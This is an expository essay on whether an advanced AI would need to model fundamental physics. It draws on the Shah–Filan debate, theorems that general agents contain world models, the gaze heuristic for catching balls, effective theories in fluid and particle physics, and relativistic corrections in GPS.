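# Does an advanced AI need fundamental physics, and which human knowledge carries over to it?

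## The question and the notions it uses

Fundamental physics is the most basic laws now known. The Standard Model, a quantum field theory, covers the known particles and every force except gravity, which general relativity covers. Researchers disagree about whether a machine would have to model these laws to act well in the world. Some hold that anything able to cope with physical reality must represent how it works, perhaps down to the most basic laws. Others think that rougher descriptions are enough for nearly everything, as they are for cooks and most engineers. The dispute also bears on how much human knowledge would be useful to such a machine. Some of that knowledge, such as the melting point of copper, is the same for everyone, but some, such as the best way to hold a pencil, depends on having a human hand.

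Much of the disagreement appears in a short exchange from August 2019, when the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah argued that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they grew more capable, because they would come to rely on roughly the same features of the world as people do, such as objects, causes and agents. He also included three-dimensional space, a concept he expected to be useful to an AI system "no matter how smart it gets".

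Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, doubted this last item. He and Shah debated it in a private Slack channel, and Filan later posted the conversation in the comments under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Asya Bergal's (2019) summary of the interview. Filan wrote that such systems would presumably start using four-dimensional, locally Minkowski spacetime instead at some point, "or quantum loops or whatever". Minkowski spacetime is the geometry of special relativity, which joins time to the three dimensions of space; "locally" allows for the curvature that general relativity adds. Filan worried that if a machine's notions of cause or agency resembled ours but had a different and more correct formal basis, people would find the machine harder to analyse.

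Shah suspected that AI systems would not use four-dimensional spacetime, because it helps with few tasks and takes more computation. He granted that they might use stranger abstractions, but quite a bit later. Filan partly agreed. He said that AI might not adopt spacetime until machines were building Dyson spheres (vast structures around a star that collect its light), and that curved spacetime takes more computation than ordinary space, though he thought flat Minkowski spacetime does not. Shah then limited his claim to AI somewhat better than humans, since people most need to align the first such systems, which could then help with their successors. In the interview he had spoken of systems ten times as intelligent as humans, but called that a terrible way to make the idea precise.

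Filan's best reply was that a system handling signals between cities or the GPS network already needs special relativity for accuracy, so a system could need relativity without building Dyson spheres. He added that using special relativity takes little more effort than using Newtonian mechanics. Shah answered that robots doing the tasks people do would develop an intuitive physics like ours, and would not use even Newtonian mechanics. He said most of the effort lies in going from rules of thumb to a formal theory of any kind. Robots with different tasks, he said, would develop a different internal physics, but still not a formal theory. Filan said he had not been accounting for that and that it seemed right.

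Filan was comparing one formal theory with another, whereas Shah was comparing formal theory with none, and they had different tasks in mind. Neither offered a measurement, so their informal conversation settles little. Filan also thought that in some situations the intuitive physics might take place in Minkowski spacetime. A machine that regularly timed radio signals could acquire habits that fit relativity without containing any of its equations.

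### What "understand" can mean

Saying that a system understands something sometimes means only that the system predicts it correctly. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, whose records of the planets were good enough to forecast their positions in the near future by interpolating between observations. Brahe had no principle that explained the records, but Freeborn credits him with some understanding, though very little.

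Prediction by itself is cheap, since a table that lists every past case gets all of them right. Freeborn rules such tables out by comparing lengths of description. Let L(D) be the number of bits it takes to write out the data item by item, L(H) the number it takes to write down a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the number it takes to write down whatever the hypothesis leaves open. The learner has compressed the data only if

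L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

A lookup table fails this test because it grows as fast as the data. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a model will work on new data. An image classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them has compressed its training pictures, but it will still fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

A stronger sense of the word requires the system to represent the mechanism. Something inside the system corresponds to the mechanism's parts and changes as they would, so the system can work out cases it has never met, including what would happen if somebody intervened. Freeborn's own account is slightly weaker. He requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and yields predictions, and he deliberately leaves out causes.

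Good predictions alone don't show whether a system represents something. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one way to find out, which is to change the system's internals and observe its behaviour. Templeton and colleagues had found a feature inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, across languages and in pictures. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This showed that the feature helped produce the model's answers. A single feature is far from a mechanism, but the same kind of test applies to larger structures.

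The most demanding sense is the ability to state the law. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought of explanation this way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates his view with a rusting metal bar. We can deduce that the bar rusts from its composition, the damp air, and a law that connects the two with rust. Some laws are deeper than others. Kepler stated that planets move in ellipses, Newton derived the ellipses from an inverse-square force, and Gauss derived the inverse square from a field that spreads evenly through three-dimensional space. None of the three had what now counts as fundamental physics, so even a machine that had to state laws might get by with shallower ones.

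Having one of these abilities does not ensure having the others. A student can recite Newton's laws and still misjudge where a fly ball will land. Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems have the opposite problem. They often understand their subject, in his thin sense, but through many locally reliable fragments whose variables do not correspond to the natural ones, and with few general principles to unite them. He tests this on small, well-defined problems in geometry, algebra and games, and sets aside the harder case of language models, which can repeat Newton's laws from text. The philosopher Henk de Regt argued that feeling one has understood something is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often feel that they understand events they have misunderstood.

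### How demanding the task is

Shah and Filan shifted between three kinds of task. The first is routine work among people, such as carrying plates or driving a delivery van. It takes place in surroundings people built for themselves, at sizes and speeds human senses can follow, and there are many past cases to learn from. The second is new engineering, where past cases no longer suffice and someone has to work out beforehand what a device will do, as the designers of satellite navigation had to when they put clocks into orbit. The third is engineering at the limits of what physics allows, such as building the fastest possible probe or the densest possible memory. Filan's Dyson spheres are closest to this kind.

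These grades apply to tasks, not machines. A system far more intelligent than any person is still doing a routine task when it carries plates. Shah stated his limit in terms of how clever the machine is, but his argument about robots depends on what they spend their time doing.

### Terms for what a system knows

Fundamental physics underlies even the most ordinary events. A hand resting on a table does not sink through it, and the deepest known explanation is the quantum behaviour of the electrons in both. A *higher-level theory* predicts well at one scale without tracking finer detail. For example, a plumber choosing a pipe considers pressure and flow, and the theory behind this, fluid mechanics, does not track individual water molecules.

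A *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Anyone who moves a glass back from the edge of a table uses one. A world model need not be a separate component. In the same interview, Shah doubted that AI systems divide neatly into a goal and a world model, and expected a mass of rules of thumb that mix the two.

An *ontology* is the set of things and properties a system uses to describe the world. A cook might describe a kitchen in terms of salt, a hot pan and a sauce about to burn, while a chemist might list sodium chloride, iron and sugars. Both descriptions are correct, but each omits details that matter for the other's purpose. Machines can form categories that no person would have chosen. Shah mentioned image classifiers with a detector for "lemon tennis balls", a category that presumably helped to sort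 the training pictures.

For a given machine, a piece of human knowledge falls into one of three categories. It *transfers* if the machine can take it from records and use it unchanged, as with the melting point of copper. The machine must *reconstruct* it if the records are not enough and it has to regain the knowledge through its own observation, trial or calculation. How hard to grip a wet glass is an example, because the answer depends on the gripper. The machine can *drop* knowledge its tasks never require. A robot without fingers, for example, does not need to know how to hold a pencil.

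How universal a piece of knowledge is does not determine whether an AI needs it. General relativity holds everywhere, as far as anyone knows, but a robot waiter can do without it. Driving on the left is a convention that only a minority of countries follow, yet a self-driving car in London is likely to crash if it doesn't know the rule.

### Catching a ball

Catching a fly ball illustrates these distinctions. In an older explanation, which *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* (2013) attributes to Saxberg, fielders perceive the ball's initial direction, speed and angle, use these to simulate its flight internally, and run to the predicted landing point. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, objects that estimating the inputs, which include the ball's mass and the air friction, is harder than the calculation itself. He holds that players use a *gaze heuristic*. When the ball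 is already high, they fix their eyes on it and adjust their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. When it is still climbing, they run so that its image rises at a constant rate.

The equations in Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, give the reason why such a rule works. Suppose that the ball starts at eye height and that air resistance is negligible. Let g be the acceleration due to gravity, v the ball's horizontal speed, T the total flight time and t the time since launch. The ball's height above the eye is then ½ g t (T − t). For someone standing where it will come down, its horizontal distance is v (T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the gaze angle γ:

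tan γ = g t / (2v).

The remaining flight time cancels, and the tangent grows in proportion to t. A player in the right place therefore sees the tangent increase at a constant rate. The ball will land behind the player if the increase speeds up and in front if it slows down. The player doesn't need to know g or v. Gigerenzer cites experiments consistent with this, in which fielders ran in slight arcs, caught the ball on the move and judged its landing point badly. The Sidewinder missile uses a related method, steering to keep a constant angle to a heat source.

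People may nevertheless use more physics than the rule requires. Aguado and López-Moliner had volunteers chase simulated balls in virtual reality, with gravity at its normal strength or 10 percent above or below it, and analysed data from eleven of them. A purely optical rule did not reproduce how the volunteers' paths changed with gravity, even with extra adjustable parameters. A model that predicts where and when the ball will land did better. It uses what the player sees, the size of the ball and a value for gravity, and it fitted best when that value was a weighted average of about one fifth Earth's gravity and four fifths the simulated gravity. The study was small, and the volunteers neither caught a real ball nor learned how well they had done. Still, varying gravity separates the two accounts, which ordinary play cannot do because they predict nearly the same paths at normal gravity.

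Whether a catcher needs physics therefore depends on what the catcher is asked to do. Catching a ball does not require stating any law, and most outfielders cannot explain how they catch. It may not even require predicting where the ball will land. If understanding means representing the mechanism, the virtual-reality results suggest that people do this to a small extent, because they expect gravity to have a certain strength. A machine that followed the gaze rule could catch without that expectation.

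Suppose somebody wants a ball-catching machine for a base on the Moon, where gravity is about one sixth of Earth's. The steering rule would still work, because the image of a ball that will land at the catcher climbs steadily whatever the value of g. But the same throw would stay up about six times as long and carry about six times as far, because flight time is 2u/g, where u is the ball's initial upward speed. A designer who could not calculate this would build a machine with too short a reach. Newton's mechanics, a higher-level theory, is enough for this calculation.

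If the object to catch is a capsule arriving at half the speed of light, whoever designs the catcher, human or machine, has to calculate with special relativity, because there are no earlier catches from which to learn a rule of thumb. As measured by the catcher, a clock on the capsule runs about 13 percent slow, and the capsule follows close behind the light that shows it coming. Both the Standard Model and general relativity build on special relativity.

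## What competent action requires an agent to model

The argument that a capable agent must model physical reality runs as follows:

1. To act usefully, an agent has to foresee what its actions will lead to.
2. To foresee this, it needs a model of its surroundings.
3. Its surroundings are physical.
4. Therefore a capable agent must model physical reality.

Concluding that an agent needs fundamental physics requires the further claim that a good enough model has to contain the most basic laws because they govern everything physical.

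The need for foresight is clearest when a task is new. A robot making tea in a strange kitchen can't try every possible order of steps, so it has to predict that an unplugged kettle won't boil. Zhu (2026) holds in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that an agent meant for many tasks must learn how its actions influence what happens next. By contrast, a fielder who follows the gaze rule doesn't need a forecast, because long practice has already fitted the rule to the task.

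An agent's surroundings are physical, but that tells us little about what it must model. *Intelligence without Robots* proposes operating systems and databases as real environments in which to study agents. An agent that tidies a database runs on a physical machine, but it needs to know which command deletes a record and can ignore how the transistors switch. "Model physical reality" can mean having a model of something that happens to be physical or describing that thing in the terms of physics, and the premises support only the first, weaker meaning.

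### Brooks's objection

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent needs no model at all. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991) he proposed that the world is its own best model. According to *Brooks*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, he meant that a robot can continually sense its surroundings instead of relying on a stored description of them. A robot that turns away whenever something comes close can cross a crowded room without a map. Its sensors will also detect a chair that somebody has moved, which a map would show in the old place. Brooks also thought that representations exist only "in the eye or mind of the observer", as a way for researchers to describe what a robot does.

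The same notes contain the objection that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed has to remember it, because by the time the bridge comes into view it may be too late to turn off. More generally, sensing gives an agent only the present state of the world, so with sensing alone it has to take an action to find out what the action would do. That is fine for a robot that can bump into a chair and back off, but not for one deciding whether a shelf will hold a piano.

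Later systems have given Brooks some support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) grant in *General agents contain world models* that "model-free" agents, which learn to act without a separate component for prediction, now handle a wide range of tasks and environments. But the researchers also cite evidence that such agents form models implicitly as they learn, and they set out to prove that any sufficiently general agent must form one.

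### What the theorem assumes and how it works

Richens and colleagues think that an older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), shows much less than its supposed conclusion that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem shows that an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pattern of responses as a model. But a heater that stays on whatever the temperature also responds in a fixed pattern, and it has no model of the house.

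Richens and colleagues start from a *controlled Markov process*, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and a table that gives, for every state s and action a, the probability P that the next state will be s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. In this setting, a world model is an estimate of the table.

The agent receives goals and acts on them. A simple goal is to reach some state immediately, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals combine into chains, whose parts the agent must achieve in order. Goals can also offer alternatives, as with the maintenance robot Richens and colleagues describe, which can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of parts in its longest chain.

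The agent's *failure rate* δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ = 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 80 percent of the time, this one must achieve it at least 72 percent of the time. The same standard applies to every goal up to depth n. The theorem holds however the agent was built or trained.

The proof extracts the table from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30 percent of pushes. The robot must step left or right, then push the door ten times. If it steps left, it achieves its goal when the door opens at most k times, and if it steps right, when the door opens more than k times. It can do nothing to improve its odds after the first step, so that step amounts to a bet on how often the door opens. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes goals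 of this type as bets.

For k = 2, the chance of at most two openings is 0.38 and the chance of more than two is 0.62, so the robot should step right. For k = 3, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so it should step left. An ideal robot switches sides at k = 3, and an onlooker who has never touched the door can infer from this that the door opens about three times in ten. The onlooker can fill in the whole table by repeating this for every state, action and outcome.

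A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 would switch at the same point, because 0.38 is not within 10 percent of 0.62. With a failure rate of 0.5 it could switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the onlooker's estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4.

### How accurate the model has to be

The size of the possible error follows from the same reasoning. Let m be the number of attempts and k* the value at which the agent switches. The agent may choose the less likely alternative only when it is nearly as likely as the other. So "k* or fewer" and "k* or more" must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is about 0.47 for δ = 0.1. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability can lie far from an average, and so k* has to be close to mP, the average number of successes. Dividing k* by m gives the estimate P̂. Each attempt adds two parts to the goal, getting into position and producing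 the outcome, and the opening move adds one more, so n = 2m + 1. The result is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For δ = 0.1 and an event that happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.105 at n = 51 (25 attempts) and 0.024 at n = 1001 (500 attempts). Long chains keep the error small even for poor performers. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on every goal up to depth 1001 still has an error of at most 0.071.

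For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the bound at n = 51 is 0.021, about twice P, so the agent may act as if the event never happened. Even a perfect agent would look ignorant at this depth, because the event has a 78 percent chance of not occurring in 25 attempts, and the best bet is always that it will not occur. At n = 1001 the bound falls to 0.005, and the agent can no longer treat the event as impossible. But the theorem counts all failures alike, even though a one-in-a-hundred brake failure matters more than a one-in-a-hundred spilt cup.

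Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no model if it pursues only immediate goals, meaning that it has to produce the desired state with its next action. Such an agent can be optimal for all these goals while its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities, because it needs to know only which action works best, not how often that action works. Brooks's proposal therefore survives for agents that react from moment to moment. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent with a single practised skill, such as the ball-catcher. It does rule out a system that can carry out long chains of new instructions in this setting without containing information about what its actions do.

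Richens and colleagues also tested the method where its guarantee does not hold. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on recordings of random behaviour in it, using longer recordings to make the agents more competent. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which makes the theorem's bound useless. Even so, the average error of the recovered probabilities shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest. The environment was very small, but the experiment suggests that the method can work even when an agent is not reliable on every goal. Nayebi has since proved a version of the theorem that requires only good average performance.

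Ordinary tasks contain bets like those in the theorem. The maintenance robot, for example, has to weigh its chance of completing the repair against its chance of finding an engineer. This is a reply to a sceptic who could say that the theorem assumes most of what it proves, because someone who wins bets on how often a door opens knows, almost by definition, how often it opens. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose a perfect agent can bet either that a door will open on one push or that it will stay shut on several pushes in a row. If it prefers to bet on three failures over one opening, but on one opening over four failures, these two choices show that the probability of the door opening is between 0.276 and 0.318, a range of about four percentage points.

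Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with one. Unlike the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, their method uses only the agent's choices, so it shows less about how the system works, but it also applies to systems whose internals nobody can inspect.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 proof covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and that see the complete state of their environment. Cifuentes removed both restrictions. If the agent chooses partly at random, the result holds only if its failure rate is below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would always reach at least half the best possible success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Randomness also weakens the bound on the error, which for δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5 rises from 0.105 to about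 0.19 with 25 attempts, and from 0.024 to about 0.032 with 500.

Cifuentes's result also extends to hidden states, even if every state looks the same to the agent. A blind robot can bet well on the door if it knows how often the door opens, even though it will never find out whether it has won. This works because the goals still refer to the true states of the world and because the robot has unlimited time. Between pushes, it can wander at random until it returns to the door. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

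The conclusion changes if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes points out that a robot to which everything looks the same could then be optimal while knowing nothing about the world behind its observations. Nayebi reaches a compatible result for predictions about observations. Different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so an agent can predict those observations well without knowing which mechanism produced them. The agent does need memory, though, because if two corridors look identical but only one leads to a locked door, it has to remember which one it entered. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) likewise argues that an agent with access only to its own history can keep what it knows about its environment only in memory.

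### From street level to fundamental physics

None of these theorems refers to quantum fields or curved spacetime. Richens and colleagues do not draw conclusions about fundamental physics, so any implication for it is an inference from the theorems' set-up. Their method recovers a table of probabilities for moving between states, which are the same states used to define the goals. If a delivery robot is competent at goals involving parcels, doors and kerbs, it must therefore have a model of those things.

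The theorem does not force the agent to model anything deeper, because two worlds could have different basic laws but the same probabilities for everyday events. The sticky door could open on 30 percent of pushes in both, parcels could fall equally often, and so on for everything the robot's goals could mention. Every plan would then have the same chance of success in either world, so an agent that is optimal in one would be optimal in the other, and its behaviour could not reveal which one it was in. Making the agent more reliable or its goals longer would make its estimates of these probabilities more accurate, but would add nothing about the basic laws. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this sort can force an agent to draw distinctions that its goals never test.

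More precise goals require more precise models. A machine that has to make a particle detector click more than k times in 500 trials needs to know the rate of clicks. But the theorem requires only that the rate be right, so a table of rates would be enough, without any quantum field theory, just as some models predict orbits without containing Newton's law. The theorem is about an agent's ability to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions, not its ability to state a law.

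An agent cannot in practice rely on a table that covers every possible state of its surroundings. A street scene that varies in only 100 yes-or-no respects has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. No agent could store a table of that size or fill it in by trial, so it has to use regularities that cover many states at once, and the laws of physics are the most general regularities known. This is a good reason to expect a capable agent to use some physics, but a weaker reason to expect it to use the Standard Model, because the regularities that shorten a description of a street include solid objects, friction and people's habits. How fundamental the useful regularities are depends on how independent each level of description is of the levels below it. Zhu makes a similar point about models in general, noting, for example, that a weather forecasting model has to capture only the aspects of the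 atmosphere that are relevant to the forecast.

### Where the real world breaks the assumptions

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail outside a simulation. Real positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of states is not finite, though dividing them into small steps usually does little harm. The assumption that every state is reachable from every other is a more serious problem, because the proof relies on the agent being able to return and try again, and no agent can return to the state before a cup was smashed. Full observation fails whenever a wall blocks the agent's view, and the 2026 results only partly address this. The Markov assumption often fails at everyday scales too. If damp wood makes the door stick, yesterday's rain affects what happens when the agent pushes it today, so the assumption holds only if the description of the state includes moisture. Richens and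 colleagues expect more realistic environments to demand even more of an agent, but their theorem doesn't prove it.

The theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, and the best argument for deeper models is that they do. Hinges rust and drivers change their habits, whereas the basic laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, stay the same. A robot that moved to a wetter climate would have to relearn an opening rate of 30 percent, but it could keep its model of how moisture swells wood. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to a sufficiently wide range of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Comparing the two results, Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals in an old one. For example, the table of probabilities alone is not enough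 to determine which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other.

A causal model still describes the world at a particular level of detail. For the door, its variables might be moisture, swelling and friction. Adding the molecules in the wood would help only if the robot faced changes, such as an unfamiliar varnish, that affect the molecules in ways those variables don't capture. An agent whose surroundings vary more widely needs a deeper model, just as the ball-catcher's designer needed Newton's mechanics for the Moon and special relativity for the capsule.

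## Why a useful model rarely reaches down to fundamental physics

Claude-Louis Navier published the equations of fluid flow in the 1820s, before anyone had proved that molecules exist. He derived them from assumptions about molecular forces that turned out to be wrong. In 1845, George Stokes reached the same equations by treating a fluid as a continuous substance. Engineers still use them because the particles that make up water affect how it flows in a pipe only through a few measurable properties.

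### Water in a pipe

Suppose an engineer wants to send water at 1 metre per second through 20 metres of smooth, level pipe with an inner diameter of 25 millimetres. To find the pressure the pump must supply, the engineer needs the pipe's length L and diameter D, the water's speed v, and two properties of water. These are its density ρ, about 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and its viscosity μ, or resistance to flowing, about 0.001 pascal-seconds at room temperature. Four of these quantities combine into the Reynolds number,

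Re = ρvD / μ,

which is 25,000 here. Flow in a pipe is smooth below about 2,000, so this flow is turbulent. Nobody has derived the friction of turbulent flow exactly, even from Navier's equations, but Heinrich Blasius fitted a formula to measurements in 1913. It gives a friction factor f = 0.316 / Re^¼, or 0.025. The pressure drop is then

Δp = f (L/D) (ρv²/2) ≈ 10,000 pascals,

about a tenth of atmospheric pressure.

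The pipe holds roughly 10 kilograms of water, or 3 × 10²⁶ molecules, and the calculation includes none of them. Another liquid with the same density and viscosity would need the same pump, whatever its molecules were like. Some liquids need a longer description. Ketchup, for example, gets thinner the faster it flows, so a single viscosity value isn't enough.

### Why the detail drops out

Averaging removes most of the microscopic detail. If molecules moved independently, the number in a small region would typically differ from its average N by about √N. A cube of water a thousandth of a millimetre across holds about 33 billion molecules, so its density would vary by about 6 parts in a million. Real water varies even less, because it resists compression.

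Some microscopic details still affect large-scale behavior after averaging. Water's viscosity depends on how strongly its molecules attract one another. An engineer couldn't guess its value but can measure it with a narrow tube and a stopwatch, and calculating it from a model of the molecules can give a worse answer. TIP3P, a water model often used in chemistry simulations, gives a viscosity only about a third of the real one.

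Physicists call a higher-level theory like fluid mechanics an *effective theory*. It represents everything below its own scale by a few constants, plus corrections that shrink as the gap between the scales widens. Everyday gravity is a simple case. If gravity had the same strength at every height, lifting a mass m by a height h would take energy mgh. In fact gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, and Newton's law gives

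E = mgh / (1 + h/R) = mgh (1 − h/R + h²/R² − …),

where R is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres. For a crane that lifts its load 10 metres, the first correction is less than two parts in a million. For a spacecraft that climbs to 400 kilometres it is about 6 percent, and whoever calculates the fuel has to include it.

The same thing happens in particle physics. In 1934 Enrico Fermi described beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron, with a single constant for the strength of the process. Physicists later discovered that the decay involves a heavy particle, the W boson. Fermi's constant already includes most of the W boson's influence. The remaining correction is roughly (E/M)², where E is the energy of the decay and M is the W boson's mass expressed as energy, and for a typical decay it is less than a billionth. Most physicists regard the Standard Model as an effective theory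 too, because it omits gravity and whatever happens at energies no experiment has reached. If they are right, nobody yet knows the lowest level, so no agent could start its model there.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asked in "Real Patterns" (1991) whether higher-level things really exist or are only a convenient way of speaking. He was mainly interested in beliefs, but his answer applies to any pattern, which he counts as real if it compresses the data. Freeborn uses the same test for understanding.

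Dennett illustrated this with John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on if exactly three are. All other cells are off. A glider is an arrangement of five "on" cells that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four steps. Knowing this, anyone can work out in their head that a lone glider will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps. Getting the same answer by applying the basic rule to every cell of a 2,000-by-2,000 grid takes 16 billion small calculations. As Dennett noted, the shortcut is risky. If the glider hits something, it may break up, and the observer has to go back to applying the rule cell by cell to find out what happens next.

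### From the laws upward

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Anderson (1972) accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that knowing those laws is enough to reconstruct the universe from them. His argument counts against the idea that a very intelligent machine should learn the basic laws first because it could then derive everything else.

His simplest example is ammonia, whose molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Chemists treat the nitrogen end as negative and the hydrogen end as positive. Yet quantum mechanics implies that a molecule in an unchanging state can't be lopsided in this way, because the laws don't favour one side over the other. The two views are compatible because the nitrogen moves back and forth through the triangle of hydrogens about 30 billion times a second, and the unchanging state is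 an equal mixture of the upright and inverted pyramids.

Heavier molecules flip more slowly, if at all. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy as ammonia, flips at a tenth of the rate, and when Anderson wrote, nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride flip at any measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never flips. A chemist who works with sugar should therefore ignore the symmetry of the laws and treat the molecule as having a fixed shape. Anderson challenged his readers to predict even ammonia's flipping from quantum mechanics without using its pyramid shape.

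Superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in certain cold materials, was harder still to explain. According to Anderson, it took physicists 30 years after they had every law they needed. He also imagined an intelligent gaseous being on Jupiter that might find ordinary crystals more baffling than superfluid helium. The same laws of physics would apply to it as to us, but it would have no experience of solids to suggest what to look for.

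Human physicists took thirty years, and a better reasoner might have needed far less. Anderson's examples show that deriving higher-level behaviour is hard, but not that a machine couldn't do it. The amount of calculation is a more serious obstacle, because greater insight doesn't necessarily reduce it.

### The cost of an exact description

An electron held in place has two basic spin states, up and down. Quantum mechanics assigns a complex number to every combination of such states, so an exact description of n two-state particles takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 50 particles, that is about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ numbers. At 16 bytes each, they fill 18 petabytes, or 18,000 one-terabyte drives. Each additional particle doubles the total. For 300 particles, the description needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

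These figures are for a description that can represent any state. Many states found in nature are simpler, and physicists have shorter ways to write them down. A quantum computer would also avoid the doubling, since 50 two-state elements can represent the 50 particles. But it would still need at least one element per particle, and someone would have to find out the particles' initial state. Even if the water molecules in the engineer's pipe were tiny billiard balls, with three numbers for position and three for velocity, listing them at 8 bytes a number would take 1.6 × 10²⁸ bytes, nearly a trillion times the 18 petabytes.

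Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists completely knew the laws behind most of physics and all of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that applying them exactly led to equations much too complicated to solve. He wanted approximate methods, and chemists have since developed many. Density functional theory, for example, works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are.

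A machine could therefore know the Standard Model perfectly and still have to plan its plumbing in terms of pressure and viscosity.

### Satellite clocks

Relativity is negligible for most things that move at everyday speeds. Its effects on an object moving at speed v are of the order of v²/c², where c is the speed of light. For a car at 30 metres per second, that is one part in 10¹⁴. Time dilation is half that, so a clock in the car would lose about 0.2 nanoseconds on a ten-hour drive.

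Navigation satellites are the best-known exception. GPS World's *Inside the box* explains that GPS satellites orbit at about 4 kilometres per second, which makes their clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day compared with clocks at sea level. Gravity is weaker at their altitude of 20,000 kilometres, which makes the clocks gain about 45 microseconds a day. The net gain is 38 microseconds a day. Filan's GPS example requires more than the special relativity he mentioned, because correcting for speed alone would increase the daily error from 38 to 45 microseconds.

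If engineers had ignored relativity, GPS satellite clocks would drift by about 38 microseconds a day. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so the apparent distance to a satellite would be wrong by that much, which is different from the error in the receiver's position. Many accounts nevertheless conclude that positions would drift by about 11 kilometres a day. Ohio State University puts the drift at about 10 kilometres a day, and Kaiser (2026), in *Secret Clocks*, puts it at more than 11. Ashby (2006), in *Relativistic Effects in the Global Positioning System*, treats gravity and speed separately, and finds a navigational error of 13.7 kilometres a day from gravity and 2.1 from speed. All these figures come from multiplying the clock error by the speed of light.

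The difference follows from the equation a receiver solves, which appears in Ashby and Nelson (2009), in *The global positioning system, relativity, and extraterrestrial navigation*. Receivers have cheap clocks, so a receiver doesn't know its own clock error, Δt_r. Apart from atmospheric delays and smaller corrections, its measurement for satellite j is

P_j = d_j + c (Δt_r − Δt_j),

where d_j is the true distance and Δt_j is the error of the satellite's clock. The receiver has four unknowns, its three coordinates and Δt_r, and finds them from the signals of four satellites. Now suppose that every satellite clock is ahead by the same amount δ. Each equation then contains Δt_r − δ where it used to contain Δt_r. The receiver gets the wrong value for its own clock error, but the coordinates that solve the equations are the same as before.

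According to GPS World, ignoring relativity would not affect the position if all the orbits were identical circles. This is very nearly true, but a small error would remain because the receiver uses the satellite's clock to work out where the satellite is, and a satellite moves about 15 centimetres in 38 microseconds.

People who use GPS to tell the time would be much worse off, because they expect an accuracy of about 100 nanoseconds and the clocks would be wrong by more than that in under four minutes. Positions would suffer too, because real orbits are slightly elliptical. A satellite moves faster and is in stronger gravity when it is closer to the Earth, so its clock runs slower there and faster when it is farther away. For an orbit with an eccentricity of 0.02, GPS World gives a clock error of up to 45 nanoseconds either way, which changes the measured distance by about 15 metres. These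 errors differ between satellites, which are at different points in different orbits, so the receiver cannot correct for them as part of its own clock error.

In the review *Relativity in the Global Positioning System*, Ashby says GPS would not work unless it carefully accounted for relativity. That is true of a system meant to give positions to within metres and times to within nanoseconds. But without the correction, a driver's position after a day would be off by far less than the popular figure of 11 kilometres.

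GPS also needs only part of general relativity. Ashby and Nelson keep just the leading terms, those proportional to 1/c², and drop the rest as too small to matter. The engineers use an effective theory here too.

### Semiconductors, lasers and nuclear energy

Other technologies depend on quantum mechanics. Replacing one silicon atom in five million with phosphorus increases the number of free electrons at room temperature about a million times. Classical physics can't explain this, but quantum mechanics can, because it restricts the energies that electrons in a crystal may have. Lasers, first built in 1960, depend on an effect Albert Einstein worked out in 1917, in which light causes an excited atom to emit more light of the same wavelength.

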